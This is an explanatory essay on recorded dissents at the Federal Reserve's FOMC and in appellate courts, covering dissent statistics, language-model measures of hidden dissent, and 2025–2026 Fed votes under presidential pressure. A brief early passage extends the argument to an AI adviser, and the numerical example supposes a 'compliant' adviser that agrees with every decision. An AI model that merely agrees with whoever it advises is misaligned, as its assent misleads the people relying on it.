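# Recorded dissents in central bank committees and appellate courts as signals of independence

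## What a recorded dissent can tell an outsider

Central banks and appeal courts make many of their most important decisions by vote, and some of them publish who voted on each side. A recorded dissent is a vote or opinion against the majority's decision, entered in a public record. For example, a central banker who wanted a lower interest rate than her colleagues can have that preference published with the decision, and an outvoted judge can publish an opinion explaining why she disagrees.

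People have long disagreed about whether a recorded dissent makes the majority easier or harder to believe. John Marshall, who became Chief Justice of the United States in 1801, moved the Supreme Court from separate opinions by each judge to a single opinion of the Court because he thought it would strengthen the Court's authority. Donald (2019), a federal appeals judge, recounts that history in *Judicial Independence, Collegiality, and the Problem of Dissent in Multi-Member Courts* and calls the right to dissent "a pillar of judicial independence". The same question arises for any adviser whose agreement others rely on, including an AI system.

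Independence means freedom to judge on the merits, without following whoever appoints, pays or controls the judge or adviser. The absolute monarchs of continental Europe allowed no such freedom. Their judges were servants who ruled in the monarch's name, and any earlier tradition of separate opinions ended, as Grimm (2010) recounts in *Some Remarks on the Use of Dissenting Opinions in Continental Europe*. Credibility is the extent to which outsiders believe that the deciders reached a decision on the merits and will keep to it. Assent is a member's or adviser's agreement with the decision, and much of what follows concerns how much an outsider should infer from it.

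### How a committee and a panel decide

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the Federal Reserve's target for short-term interest rates, has twelve seats. Seven belong to the governors of the Federal Reserve Board and five to representatives of the regional Reserve Banks, whom the banks' directors elect for one-year terms. Under the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Rules and Authorizations* (2026), a secretary records the votes and the reasons for each action. Members vote on the wording of the public statement as well as on the rate. On April 29, 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) listed eight members in favour of holding the rate and four against. Stephen Miran wanted a cut, while Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan accepted the rate but objected to a hint of further cuts in the statement. This was a named vote, meaning that the published record showed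 how each member voted. In June the committee gave only a bare tally of 12–0 (Yardeni Research, *FOMC Statements*, 2026). A bare tally loses nothing when everyone agrees, but a bare 8–4 in April would have hidden who the four dissenters were and that they dissented for opposing reasons.

In a US court of appeals, court staff assign three judges to a case at random, and the judges play no part in the assignment, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's public guide. The judges read each side's written arguments and in many cases question the lawyers for about 15 minutes a side. They hear no witnesses and take no new evidence, the Judicial Learning Center explains, because their task is to review what the trial court did on the record it had. Two votes decide the case, and the majority publishes an opinion giving its reasons. The third judge can join that opinion or write against it.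 A dissenter on such a panel is always the only one, as Donald notes, whereas a committee of twelve may have several dissenters.

### How a record can help or hurt the majority

When outsiders see members vote against the majority, they learn that members are free to object and can give more weight to the votes in favour. Charles Evans Hughes, later Chief Justice, made this argument in 1928. He conceded that published dissents weaken a judgment, but held that public confidence ultimately rests on "the character and independence of the judges", and that judges should not give up their independence to reach unanimity.

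The argument is weaker where members dissent only over large matters. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg described this as her own practice, in a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ginsburg on Dissenting Opinions*. Her assent in a minor case could therefore mean that she agreed, or that her disagreement was too small to be worth the trouble. Law & Liberty's *The Indispensability of Judicial Dissent* objects that a judge is paid to give an honest view of the law and so should dissent whenever she disagrees. If every judge did, assent would reliably show agreement. Few institutions work that way, and many have a unanimity norm, the expectation that members vote with the majority unless they disagree strongly. Breaking that norm is unpleasant. Thomas Hoenig, who sat on the FOMC until 2011 and repeatedly cast its only dissenting vote, told Levin (2023), in *What kind of signal does FOMC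 unanimity send to markets*, that being one against eleven made him wonder whether he had missed something. His votes are good evidence that he was independent, but much weaker evidence about the other eleven members.

A recorded dissent can also suggest that both sides had a hearing, especially if the dissenter gives reasons. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law on compulsory sterilisation, and the published report ends with "Mr. Justice Butler dissents." A reader can learn from this that Butler objected, but not whether the majority considered his argument. A written dissent puts pressure on the majority to respond, because readers can see whether it did. Donald cites a finding by Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner that majority opinions are 20% longer when there is a dissent, though she warns that the divided cases may be harder.

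A recorded dissent can also be a clue to later decisions. The Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), and Justice Harlan's lone dissent became the law 58 years later. Rate-setters move faster. After three members objected to the April 2026 wording, the June statement no longer contained the sentence about "additional adjustments" to the rate. The same three voted for a rise in July (Federal Reserve, 2026), and the committee raised the rate in September. An outsider who followed them would have expected the rise before it came, but one who followed Miran, who dissented for a cut on the same day in April, would have been wrong. A dissent is therefore a clue to the next decision only if the outsider can tell which dissenters the committee is moving towards.

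Despite these benefits, a dissent is also a statement, by someone well placed to know, that the majority got it wrong. Judge Learned Hand called dissent "disastrous" because it cancels the impression of solidarity on which he thought a court's authority depends. The writer Alan Barth took the milder view that a dissent casts doubt on the majority opinion, but that a court that takes only difficult cases cannot avoid this. Ginsburg told of a foreign observer who was at first dismayed by an openly divided ruling, but then concluded that a legal system able to tolerate such a display must be very secure. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that the same dissent can both lower and raise one person's confidence in a legal system.

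The other drawback of naming dissenters is that it exposes factions. Once Hammack, Kashkari and Logan had dissented together twice, outsiders could treat them as a bloc and count how many more votes it needed. A Federal Reserve governor quoted in William Blair's *Dissent at the Fed and What Will Happen in 2026* saw no harm in disagreement itself but worried about a 7–5 split, where one member changing sides would change the whole path of policy. Bumatay, who had written more than 50 dissents in a short career as an appeal judge, had a related worry about himself. In *The Value of Dissent* (2024), he asked whether he was helping to shape the law or adding to division. Frequent dissenters also risk being taken less seriously. Donald likens them to a guard dog that barks so constantly that its owners ignore it when a real intruder comes.

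### What an assent is worth

A numerical example illustrates the claim that agreement is more informative when an adviser is free to object. Suppose that a decision has a 0.7 probability of being sound, and that an independent adviser agrees with 90% of sound decisions and 40% of unsound ones. In 100 decisions, the adviser agrees with 63 of the 70 sound ones and 12 of the 30 unsound ones, or 75 in all. An outsider who hears the adviser agree should therefore put the probability that the decision is sound at 63/75, or 0.84.

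If 70 of 100 decisions are sound, a compliant adviser still agrees with all 100, so the adviser's agreement leaves the probability that a decision is sound at 0.70. Poisson derived the equivalent result for witnesses in *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements* (English translation, 2019): testimony that is as likely to be false as true leaves the prior probability unchanged.

Most outsiders do not know which kind of adviser they are dealing with. An outsider who thinks the two kinds equally likely expects the adviser to assent 87.5% of the time, and expects the decision to be sound and the adviser to assent 66.5% of the time. The probability that a decision is sound, given assent, is therefore 0.665/0.875, or 0.76. Because of the doubt about the adviser, assent raises that probability by six points instead of fourteen.

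A record of past votes can reduce that doubt. The independent adviser agrees 75% of the time, so it has about a 0.3% chance (0.75^20) of agreeing twenty times in a row, while the compliant adviser always agrees. The table shows how the odds change for an outsider who started with even odds.

| Earlier agreements in a row | Chance of that run from an independent adviser | Odds that the adviser is compliant | Probability that the next decision is sound, given assent |
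|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 24% | 4 to 1 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 5.6% | 18 to 1 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 315 to 1 | 0.70 |

Even an outsider who began 99% sure that the adviser was independent would, after twenty agreements, think compliance about three times as likely.

One dissent reverses all of this, because a compliant adviser never dissents. The outsider can then give every decision the adviser later assents to the full 0.84 probability of being sound. The decision that drew the dissent drops from 0.70 to 0.28, because only 7 of the 25 decisions in a hundred that the independent adviser opposes are sound. Across all hundred decisions, 75 at 0.84 and 25 at 0.28 average 0.70, which is where the outsider started. Dissent therefore separates more believable decisions from less believable ones, but it cannot make every decision more believable to someone who reasons correctly.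 It can still raise average confidence where outsiders doubt an adviser who is in fact independent. They give decisions with its assent only 0.76 while marking down those it opposes in full, which averages 0.64, and a record that removes their doubt brings the average back up to 0.70. The majority can gain more than that if it drops or repairs the decisions the adviser opposes.

The twenty-agreement result depends on assumptions that may not hold for real committees and courts. If all twenty decisions were sound, an independent adviser would agree with every one about 12% of the time, so full agreement is unusual but not strong evidence against independence. Bargaining is a bigger problem, because a log of final votes omits what members changed before voting. Donald describes majorities that soften an opinion to meet a colleague's objections, so that the dissent never appears. Well into the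 twentieth century, more than nine in ten Supreme Court decisions came with a single opinion, but it would be rash to infer that the justices were compliant. A count of disagreements also cannot by itself reveal staged dissent, which is produced to look independent and is unrelated to the merits.

Groups need one more step, because several members may vote the same way for the same bad reason. Two independent advisers who both agree raise the probability to 0.92. If the second merely copies the first, it stays at 0.84. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), on evidence in criminal trials, gives the general remedy, which is to weigh the testimony together instead of item by item. For votes, that means comparing how likely the whole pattern would be under each hypothesis:

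$$LR = \frac{P(\text{all the votes} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{all the votes} \mid \text{unsound})}$$

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models how much unanimous agreement proves when there is a small chance that a hidden fault sways everybody. In its police line-up example, each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but in 1% of line-ups a fault leads 90% of witnesses to pick the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses, then falls, and never reaches 95%. The paper applies the same model to the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all 23 judges voted to convict.

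With the paper's figures for judges (borrowed from studies of juries) and a 1% chance of biased proceedings, the probability of guilt is about 0.59 after a 23–0 vote and 0.79 after a 22–1 vote. For a body of twelve, it is 0.87 after a unanimous vote and 0.97 with one dissent. For three judges the effect reverses, and a dissent lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.89. In a large group, losing one vote barely weakens the case for guilt, while the dissent is strong evidence against a bias that affected everyone. On a panel of three, the lost vote is a third of the evidence. These numbers are illustrative, since Gunn and colleagues chose the strength of the bias arbitrarily and acknowledge that judges who confer do not vote independently. Still, under this model Hughes and Hand could both be right, if their claims apply to bodies of different sizes that are suspected of different faults.

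In any actual case, we can ask whose belief a dissent changed, about what, and by how much. On October 28, 2026, the FOMC voted 10–2 to leave rates alone, with both dissenters wanting a rise. According to Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision*, investors had put the chance of a rise below 10% earlier that day, so they largely expected the hold. Short-term Treasury yields still rose slightly, and The Business Times' *After Fed's expected hold on rates, Warsh paints sanguine picture* reports that traders took the split to mean a rise postponed to December. The split changed bond traders' beliefs about the next meeting, but the change was small enough that yields fell again while the chairman was still taking questions. Bond yields are a poor way to find out whether anyone thought better or worse of the decision to hold.

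## Dissenting votes at the Federal Reserve since 1936

The Federal Reserve has recorded dissents on the FOMC since the committee took its modern form in 1936. It also publishes full meeting transcripts after five years, so economists can compare members' votes with what they said shortly before. Few other committees let outsiders check how much disagreement is missing from the public vote.

### Who votes, and when the public finds out

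Reserve Bank presidents hold five of the twelve votes on the FOMC. The president of the New York bank always has one, and the other eleven presidents take turns in the remaining four. Presidents without a vote still join the discussion, as the Kansas City Fed explains, so a full meeting has nineteen participants. The President of the United States nominates the Fed's governors and the Senate confirms them. Each Reserve Bank's directors choose its president, subject to the governors' approval.

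The committee meets eight times a year. Members discuss the economy, say which policy they would prefer, and then vote on the chairman's proposal. Before 1994 the committee did not announce its decisions, so investors had to infer the new interest rate from the Fed's trades in Treasury securities. *The effect of FOMC votes on financial markets* (Madeira and Madeira, 2019) describes how disclosure changed after that. The committee issued its first statement in February 1994 but left out the votes, which appeared in the minutes about six weeks after the meeting, by which time the committee had usually met again. From March 2002 the statement gave each member's vote and each dissenter's reason, and since 2005 the committee has published the minutes three weeks after each meeting.

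*GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (Peskoff, Wachspress and colleagues, 2024) describes a strong norm of unanimity on the FOMC, where modest disagreements do not merit a dissent. One of its authors, Alan Blinder, is a former vice chairman of the Fed. The paper quotes Daniel Tarullo, then a governor, telling colleagues in 2016 that he had "abstained rather than dissented" for several years because it was "institutionally important for us to project an ability to agree". Laurence Meyer, another former governor, described something like a quota, in which the rest should hold back once two members had dissented. That convention has loosened, since three members dissented together at meetings in 2011, 2014 and 2016.

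Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, suggests that members who disagree with a decision may still vote for it because they fear weakening the institution or feel they owe support to a chairman who has to defend the policy before Congress. They may also hope that speaking up will influence the next decision. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, found evidence that dissenters also lose influence. They read the transcripts of 268 meetings from 1966 to 1990, recorded the interest rate that each participant wanted, and estimated how much each preference affected the decision. The chairman's preference carried through almost one for one, and everyone else's much less. After a member dissented, her influence on later decisions fell, and it fell further with each new dissent.

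Howes and colleagues interpret this as punishment for breaking ranks. Another possible explanation is that a member whose views are drifting away from the committee's will both dissent more and get her way less. In either case, a member who wants to change policy has a reason to save her dissents for large disagreements.

### Eighty years of dissents

Thornton and Wheelock (2014), in *Making sense of dissents*, compiled every dissent on monetary policy from 1936 to 2013. The St. Louis Fed's *A Timeline of “No” Votes* extends their data to 2016, by which time members had cast 480 dissents.

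| Chairman | Term | Dissents | Dissents per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriner Eccles | 1934–48 | 13 | 0.23 |
| Thomas McCabe | 1948–51 | 0 | 0.00 |
| William McChesney Martin | 1951–70 | 137 | 0.51 |
| Arthur Burns | 1970–78 | 63 | 0.62 |
| G. William Miller | 1978–79 | 27 | 1.42 |
| Paul Volcker | 1979–87 | 92 | 1.23 |
| Alan Greenspan | 1987–2006 | 82 | 0.54 |
| Ben Bernanke | 2006–14 | 48 | 0.73 |
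| Janet Yellen (to 2016) | 2014–18 | 18 | 0.78 |

Eccles cast three of the early dissents and is the only person to have dissented while serving as chairman. After the Second World War nobody dissented until 1957. The committee had been meeting only four times a year and issuing vague instructions, and Thornton and Wheelock think members may have found little in them to oppose. Dissents became regular once the committee met every few weeks and all its members voted on the instructions to its trading desk.

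Dissents peaked in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation and unemployment were both unusually high. They were less frequent under Greenspan, and 2000 and 2004 were the first calendar years since 1957 without one. Dissents became more frequent again with the financial crisis, and from August 2011 to December 2013, twenty meetings in a row had at least one dissenter.

Dissents make up a small share of votes at the Federal Reserve but occur in many of its meetings. *The origins of monetary policy disagreement* (Madeira, Madeira and Santos Monteiro, 2019) reports that only 6.4% of votes between 1957 and early 2018 were dissents. Each meeting has about ten voters, however, and about 40% of meetings between 1994 and 2018 had at least one dissent. Dissent was also spread across many members. Of the 147 people who served between 1957 and early 2018, 81 dissented at least once, and only four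 did so in half or more of their votes.

Bank presidents and governors have tended to dissent in opposite directions. Of the 421 dissents up to 2016 with a clear direction, presidents cast 227, and 84% of those were for tighter policy, which usually means a higher interest rate. Governors cast 194, and 64% of those were for easier policy. Some researchers attribute this to appointment, because governors, unlike bank presidents, owe their jobs to politicians who may want lower rates because they face elections. Others point to differences in career background. However, Tootell (1991) found no significant difference between the two groups' voting.

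Governors later almost stopped dissenting. Thornton (2021), in *The Fed Suffers From Too Much Groupthink*, counted only two dissents by governors since 1995. Even if only four governors had voted at each of eight meetings a year, that would be two dissents in more than 800 votes. In the numerical example of the compliant adviser, a run of twenty agreements was enough to make an outsider suspicious. The governors may have had a better reason to agree, since they work together in Washington and can settle differences before a meeting, but an outsider who saw only the votes could not have distinguished this from compliance.

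In *Agree to Disagree*, Tsang and Yang (2025) report a later total of 503 dissents up to September 17, 2025. That implies only 23 new dissents in almost nine years: ten for tighter policy, ten for easier policy and three for neither.

### Why inflation and unemployment predict so little

Thornton and Wheelock found that members dissented more when the economy was in trouble only during the late 1970s and early 1980s. At other times, the number of dissents was not correlated with inflation or unemployment. The dissenters' stated reasons help explain why. Many disagreed about how to reach the committee's goals or how tight policy already was, and people can disagree about either at any rate of inflation. Others objected to the wording of the instructions.

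Madeira and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the source of inflation. When demand is strong, prices and output rise together, and a higher interest rate brings both back down. A supply shock, such as a jump in the price of oil, raises prices but reduces output, so a higher rate lowers inflation but worsens the loss of output. Hawks, who care more about inflation, and doves, who care more about output and jobs, can agree on how to respond to strong demand but not to a supply shock.

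Their model makes this precise. Each member has a preferred interest rate $r_i$, and dissents if it is far enough from the committee's rate $r$:

$$|r_i - r| \ge \alpha$$

The threshold $\alpha$ stands for the unanimity norm: the more the committee values consensus, the higher it is. With the numbers in the paper's example, the distance between a member and the chairman is

$$r_i - r = 0.25\,[(a_i - 1.5)\,\pi + (b_i - 0.5)\,y]$$

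where $\pi$ is inflation relative to its target, $y$ is output relative to its normal level, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights that the member puts on each. A hawk has weights of 2 and 0.25. If strong demand pushes both inflation and output one point too high, the hawk wants a rate about 0.06 points above the chairman's. If a supply shock pushes inflation one point up and output one point down, she wants a rate about 0.19 points higher, which is three times the gap at the same rate of inflation. With a threshold of 0.1, she would dissent only after the supply shock.

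To test this on the actual votes from 1957 to 2018, the researchers used a standard statistical model of the US economy to separate past movements in inflation caused by supply from those caused by demand. Dissent was more frequent when supply shocks drove inflation and less frequent when demand shocks did. The result held when they identified the shocks by a different method. This can explain why earlier researchers found so little, since the inflation rate alone does not show whether supply or demand shocks are behind it, and the two have opposite effects on dissent. The finding depends on sorting the shocks correctly, and nobody can observe the shocks directly.

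### How share prices respond to a split vote

Before March 2002, investors learned the Federal Reserve's decision immediately but the vote only weeks later, and from then on they learned both together. Madeira and Madeira used this change to estimate how the stock market responds to the vote itself. They measured how much the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, moved from ten minutes before to twenty minutes after each of 200 announcements between February 1994 and January 2018.

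| Period | After unanimous votes | After split votes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 to January 2002, vote published weeks later | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.06 points |
| March 2002 to 2018, vote in the statement | +0.16% | −0.23% | −0.38 points |

The difference is small enough to be chance in the earlier period but highly significant in the later one, when shares fell after 63% of split votes and only 39% of unanimous ones. Results for a one-hour window were similar. The change between the periods, 0.44 points, matters most for the argument. The paper's standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.20 for this change, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

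The researchers tested other explanations for the gap. It remained after they allowed for surprises in the interest rate decision, recessions, and whether the Fed was in the middle of raising or cutting rates. It was present before the financial crisis, although that result rests on only seven split votes, six of which were followed by a fall in share prices. Statements with and without dissents from the same years had similar lengths and wording. The researchers also ran a test to find when the market's response to split meetings changed, without specifying a date in advance. The test identified the first meeting whose statement included a dissent.

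Even so, dissents do not occur at random. Members dissent when something worries them, and investors reading the statement may be reacting to the same thing. The comparison with the 1990s helps only if nothing else about split meetings changed around 2002. The researchers also could not determine how a dissent lowers share prices. On average, Treasury futures prices did not respond to split votes, even though interest rates are the obvious route, since most dissenters wanted higher ones. The small rise in yields after the October 2026 split was therefore not typical. Volatility did not differ either. Trading in share futures was about a third heavier after split votes, but heavier trading normally accompanies higher prices.

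The fall in share prices does not show that the Fed lost credibility. A dissent for higher rates might persuade investors that the committee takes inflation more seriously than they had thought, which would raise the Fed's credibility but could well lower share prices. Madeira and colleagues suggest that investors may instead learn from a split vote that a supply shock is at work, which monetary policy cannot fully offset. That would be bad news about the economy and would have little to do with trust in the committee.

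The inflation that bond investors expect in the distant future is a better measure of credibility, because investors who think a divided committee is less likely to control inflation should expect higher inflation later. Madeira and Madeira found that neither split nor unanimous votes affected a standard measure of this, the five-year forward inflation expectation rate, over the following day. With 59 split votes, they could have missed a small effect. The measure also covers only half of credibility as defined here, because it reflects whether investors expect the Fed to keep to its goals but not whether they think it reached a particular decision on the merits.

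### Measuring the disagreement that votes leave out

Hidden dissent is disagreement that a member voices in deliberation before voting with the majority. The simplest way to find it is to read the transcripts, as Meade did for the meetings of 1989 to 1997. She noted whether each participant agreed with Greenspan's proposal and compared that with the vote. By the corrected figures, 11.8% of voters voiced disagreement with his proposed interest rate, and 7.5% dissented in the official vote. Her article originally gave the first figure as 28%, but the economists Francisco Ruge-Murcia and Alessandro Riboni noticed an error. Studies that rely on the older number considerably overstate the gap between voiced and official dissent. About 19% of voters disagreed with what Greenspan proposed to signal about future rates.

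Disagreement was more common among participants without a vote, 19.3% of whom opposed the proposed rate. The two groups may simply have held different views, since the non-voters were all bank presidents and the voters included the governors, so this gap alone does not show that having a vote makes people more cautious about what they say. Comparing the same president with and without a vote is more informative. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026) did this in *Reading the Room with AI* and found no detectable difference, though they say their test could miss a modest one.

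Because reading transcripts by hand is slow, Peskoff and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to rate each speaker at each meeting from 1994 to 2016 on a five-point scale from dovish to hawkish. They used it to rate each sentence of the public statements on the same scale. The researchers counted a document as containing disagreement if it had at least one hawkish and one dovish rating. By that rule, 82% of transcripts but only 47% of statements contained disagreement.

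The comparison is limited evidence, because a transcript covers well over a dozen speakers and is likely to include at least one hawk and one dove. Two members can also differ in tone while wanting the same interest rate. The validation was also weak. When GPT-4 rated whole statements, it matched human ratings with an F1 score of only 0.57, where 1 is perfect, although most of its errors were between neighbouring categories. In a separate check of 25 ratings, an expert agreed confidently with 19.

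Tsang and Yang had the better idea of letting real dissents define what disagreement sounds like. Their method has five steps:

1. They took the transcripts from 1976 to 2018 and collected everything that each voting member said at each meeting, leaving out sentences with no economic content. This gave 3,523 usable cases, of which 244 (6.9%) ended in a dissent.
2. A language model called Sentence-BERT converted each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, such that sentences with similar meanings have similar numbers.
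3. A second model compared the member's sentences with the chairman's. The chairman votes with the majority, so his remarks served as a stand-in for the decision.
4. The researchers trained this model to predict from the comparison whether the member had dissented. They showed it dissents and assents equally often, because otherwise it could have done well by always predicting assent.
5. The trained model gives each member a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability of a dissent. A high score for somebody who voted with the majority indicates hidden dissent, and the average score of all the voters measures how divided the meeting was.

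Committee members sometimes voice disagreement without casting a dissenting vote. At the May 1998 meeting, for example, Cathy Minehan, president of the Boston Reserve Bank, argued that inflation risks called for tighter policy, but she voted with the committee to leave the rate unchanged.

The model correctly predicted 84.2% of votes from transcripts it had not seen in training. Always predicting assent would have been right 93% of the time if the test cases had the same mix of votes as the whole set. If the model were right 84.2% of the time about both dissents and assents, then in 1,000 votes it would flag 58 of the 69 dissents, along with 147 of the 931 assents. Those 147 could be the hidden dissents it was built to find, or they could be mistakes. Accuracy is the wrong measure because it doesn't distinguish between the two.

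The case for the method therefore has to rest on other evidence. Hidden dissent was higher when inflation was high and unemployment low, and economic conditions accounted for about 23% of its variation between meetings. The official votes had no significant relationship with inflation or unemployment. Scores that were only noise should not show this pattern. A more direct check uses the participants' anonymous views of the appropriate interest rate, which the committee has published since 2012. Meetings at which these views were further apart had higher hidden dissent scores, although the spread explained only a little over 12% of the variation. Together, these results make it likely that the scores reflect real disagreement, but they do not establish that any one member with a high score secretly opposed the decision.

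Another limitation is that the scores don't show the direction of disagreement. Jerry Jordan, a bank president, dissented for easier policy in October 1992 and for a larger rate increase in March 1994, and the model scored him 0.82 and 0.80. Tsang and Yang see this as a strength, because both times Jordan complained that the Fed was not doing enough to make its policy credible. But an outsider trying to predict interest rates would need to know whether the hidden dissenters want easier or tighter policy.

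### Does hidden dissent help to forecast growth?

Five years is too long for most users to wait for a transcript, so Tsang and Yang trained another model to estimate a meeting's score from its minutes. In November 2026, Ortiz and Rodrigo, economists at BBVA Research, tested whether the minutes-based score improves forecasts of US economic growth.

The researchers began with a forecasting model that uses 123 public economic and financial series. It predicts a range of outcomes for growth over the next four quarters, expressed as 19 percentiles, and they scored it by how far those percentiles were from actual growth. They then added one measure from the minutes at a time and checked whether the score improved over 70 forecasts, from late 2008 to early 2026. They fixed the measures and tests in writing before producing any forecasts, which matters because with so few forecasts, a researcher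 who tries enough combinations will eventually find one that improves the score by chance.

Adding hidden dissent reduced the forecast error by 4.1%, or by 5.9% if the original model also included an index of financial conditions. Most of the gain was in the middle of the range. Hidden dissent did less to predict severe slowdowns, and it improved forecasts of weak growth only in some versions of the model. Adding the committee's own description of the risks to the economy did not improve the forecasts. Adding the length of the minutes, as a control, made them worse.

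Growth tended to exceed what the public data implied when hidden dissent was high and to fall short when it was low. Ortiz and Rodrigo conclude that members disagreed about how to interpret the data, and that the extent of their disagreement indicated whether the standard forecast would be too low or too high.

The researchers took seven measures from the minutes, but none was a count of dissenting votes, so the experiment did not directly compare hidden dissent with recorded votes as predictors of growth. It showed that the minutes contain useful information about disagreement beyond the public data. The researchers suggest that at the Bank of England, where members dissent more readily, the votes themselves may contain that information, but they did not test this.

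When they replaced the scores from the minutes with scores from the transcripts, the improvement disappeared, although the transcript scores covered only 41 of the forecasts. This result is harder to explain, because if hidden dissent helps by capturing what members really think, their actual words should work at least as well as an official summary written afterwards. Perhaps the people who write the minutes pick out the disagreements that matter, or perhaps the minutes score measures something other than disagreement. Tsang and Yang trained their models on transcripts up to 2018, so a forecaster reading the minutes in 2010 could not have computed the score.

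Evidence on whether investors notice hidden dissent is mixed. Tsang and Yang found that share prices fell and ten-year Treasury yields rose in the two weeks or so after the release of minutes with high hidden-dissent scores. Ortiz and Rodrigo found that an unusually high score moved two-year yields by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

### How much a tally reveals

Meade's corrected figures imply that roughly 5% to 13% of assents concealed an objection from a member who had just argued for a different interest rate. Voters in her data assented about 677 times, dissented about 55 times, and voiced disagreement with the proposed rate about 86 times. The low figure assumes that all the dissents came from members who had objected to the rate, which leaves about 31 objections followed by an assent. The high figure assumes that none did, which leaves all 86.

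A single member's assent was thus a fairly reliable guide to what that member had said in the meeting, but a unanimous vote was not a reliable sign that every voter had argued for the same rate. If ten voters acted independently, the chance that at least one of them had argued for a different rate is between about 38% and 74%. The true figure is probably towards the lower end or below it, because objections tend to cluster in the same meetings. A tally also leaves out up to seven participants who have no vote, and in Meade's data they objected more often than the voters did.

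In an extreme case, the vote tally can conceal which side had more support. Blinder has described a meeting at which, according to the transcript, a clear majority preferred a different decision from the one the committee adopted. That can happen when the chairman backs a proposal that most members would rather accept than oppose in public. If the chairman has instead bargained with his colleagues and adjusted his proposal to suit them, their agreement is genuine.

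Dissent tallies from different periods are hard to compare. Howes and colleagues found that even members who wanted a very different interest rate rarely dissented, and that the best predictor of a dissent was who was chairman at the time, regardless of how much members disagreed. A 12–0 vote under one chairman may reflect as much disagreement as a 10–2 vote under another. Before interpreting a rise in dissents, an outsider needs to know whether members disagree more or are only more willing to show it.

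## Federal Reserve dissents under presidential pressure, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, President Donald Trump made it clear that he wanted the Federal Reserve to lower interest rates. He repeatedly criticised Jerome Powell, the Fed's chairman until May 2026, for failing to do so, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fed holds rates steady, with three officials dissenting*. Members dissented at nine of the FOMC's eleven meetings from July 2025 to October 2026, some for the policy Trump wanted and some against it. Whether a dissent looks independent depends heavily on which side it took.

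### The pressure to cut rates

By law, a president can remove a Fed governor only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook, whom President Biden had appointed in 2022. Her term runs until 2038, so removing her would give Trump a seat he could not otherwise expect to fill. His administration accuses her of naming two properties as her main home in 2021 mortgage applications. Cook denies wrongdoing, and her lawyers say any errors were unintentional, according to a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, *Ông Trump tiếp tục gây sức ép* (2026). She argues that Trump wants to force the Fed to lower borrowing costs.

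In June 2026 the Supreme Court blocked Trump from removing Cook while her case continued. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* gives the vote as 5–4. Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that the Court held the Fed's design depends on both actual independence and "the appearance of independence." The Court did not decide whether the accusation amounted to cause, and a footnote left Trump free to try again if he gave Cook notice and a chance to respond.

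On October 9, Trump set up a committee of inquiry and ordered Cook to attend a hearing in early November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). One of the committee's three members is Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser. The White House later moved the hearing to December 14, after the FOMC's December meeting. On November 17, Cook's lawyers said she would not attend, because the committee appeared to have already decided the outcome.

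Trump also chose a new chairman, Kevin Warsh, expecting him to cut rates, according to The Straits Times' *US Fed hikes rates, sees more tightening*. Warsh, a former Fed governor who had reviewed the Bank of England's transparency in 2014, took office in late May 2026. In early September Trump threatened to stop trade with countries that run trade surpluses with the United States if the Fed did not cut rates, as Global Times' *US Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026) reports.

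### Who dissented, and in which direction

The June 2026 vote was the first unanimous one since June 2025, according to *Fed Holds Rates Steady, Some Officials Predict Hikes*, published by NAM, a manufacturers' trade association. The table begins in September 2025, when Stephen Miran, a Trump appointee, joined the committee. The Federal Reserve named each dissenter and what he or she preferred (Federal Reserve, 2025; from January, Federal Reserve, 2026). The names for December 2025 come from de Chazal (2025), an economist at the investment firm William Blair. *Fed holds rates steady as a governor and president dissent together* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the Fed's October 2026 statement.

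| Meeting | Decision | Vote | Dissents for a lower rate | Dissents for tighter policy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Cut of ¼ point | 11–1 | Miran (cut of ½) | – | Federal Reserve |
| October 2025 | Cut of ¼ point | 10–2 | Miran (cut of ½) | Schmid (no cut) | Federal Reserve |
| December 2025 | Cut of ¼ point | 9–3 | Miran (cut of ½) | Goolsbee, Schmid (no cut) | de Chazal |
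| January 2026 | No change | 10–2 | Miran, Waller (cut of ¼) | – | Federal Reserve |
| March 2026 | No change | 11–1 | Miran (cut of ¼) | – | Federal Reserve |
| April 2026 | No change | 8–4 | Miran (cut of ¼) | Hammack, Kashkari, Logan (accepted the rate, opposed the hint of cuts) | Federal Reserve |
| June 2026 | No change | 12–0 | – | – | Federal Reserve |
| July 2026 | No change | 9–3 | – | Hammack, Kashkari, Logan (rise of ¼) | Federal Reserve |
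| September 2026 | Rise of ¼ point | 12–0 | – | – | Global Times |
| October 2026 | No change | 10–2 | – | Cook, Hammack (rise of ¼) | Gioino |

Miran, Christopher Waller and Cook voted as governors, and the other dissenters were all presidents of regional Reserve Banks.

The Fed's statements give each dissenter's preference but not the economic argument for it, and the minutes don't name the people whose arguments they report. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for July report that "several participants" favoured a rate rise because price increases appeared broad. A few of them added that raising rates early would help avoid a steeper and costlier series of rises later. Participants include non-voting Reserve Bank presidents, so a reader cannot tell which of these arguments Hammack, Kashkari or Logan made.

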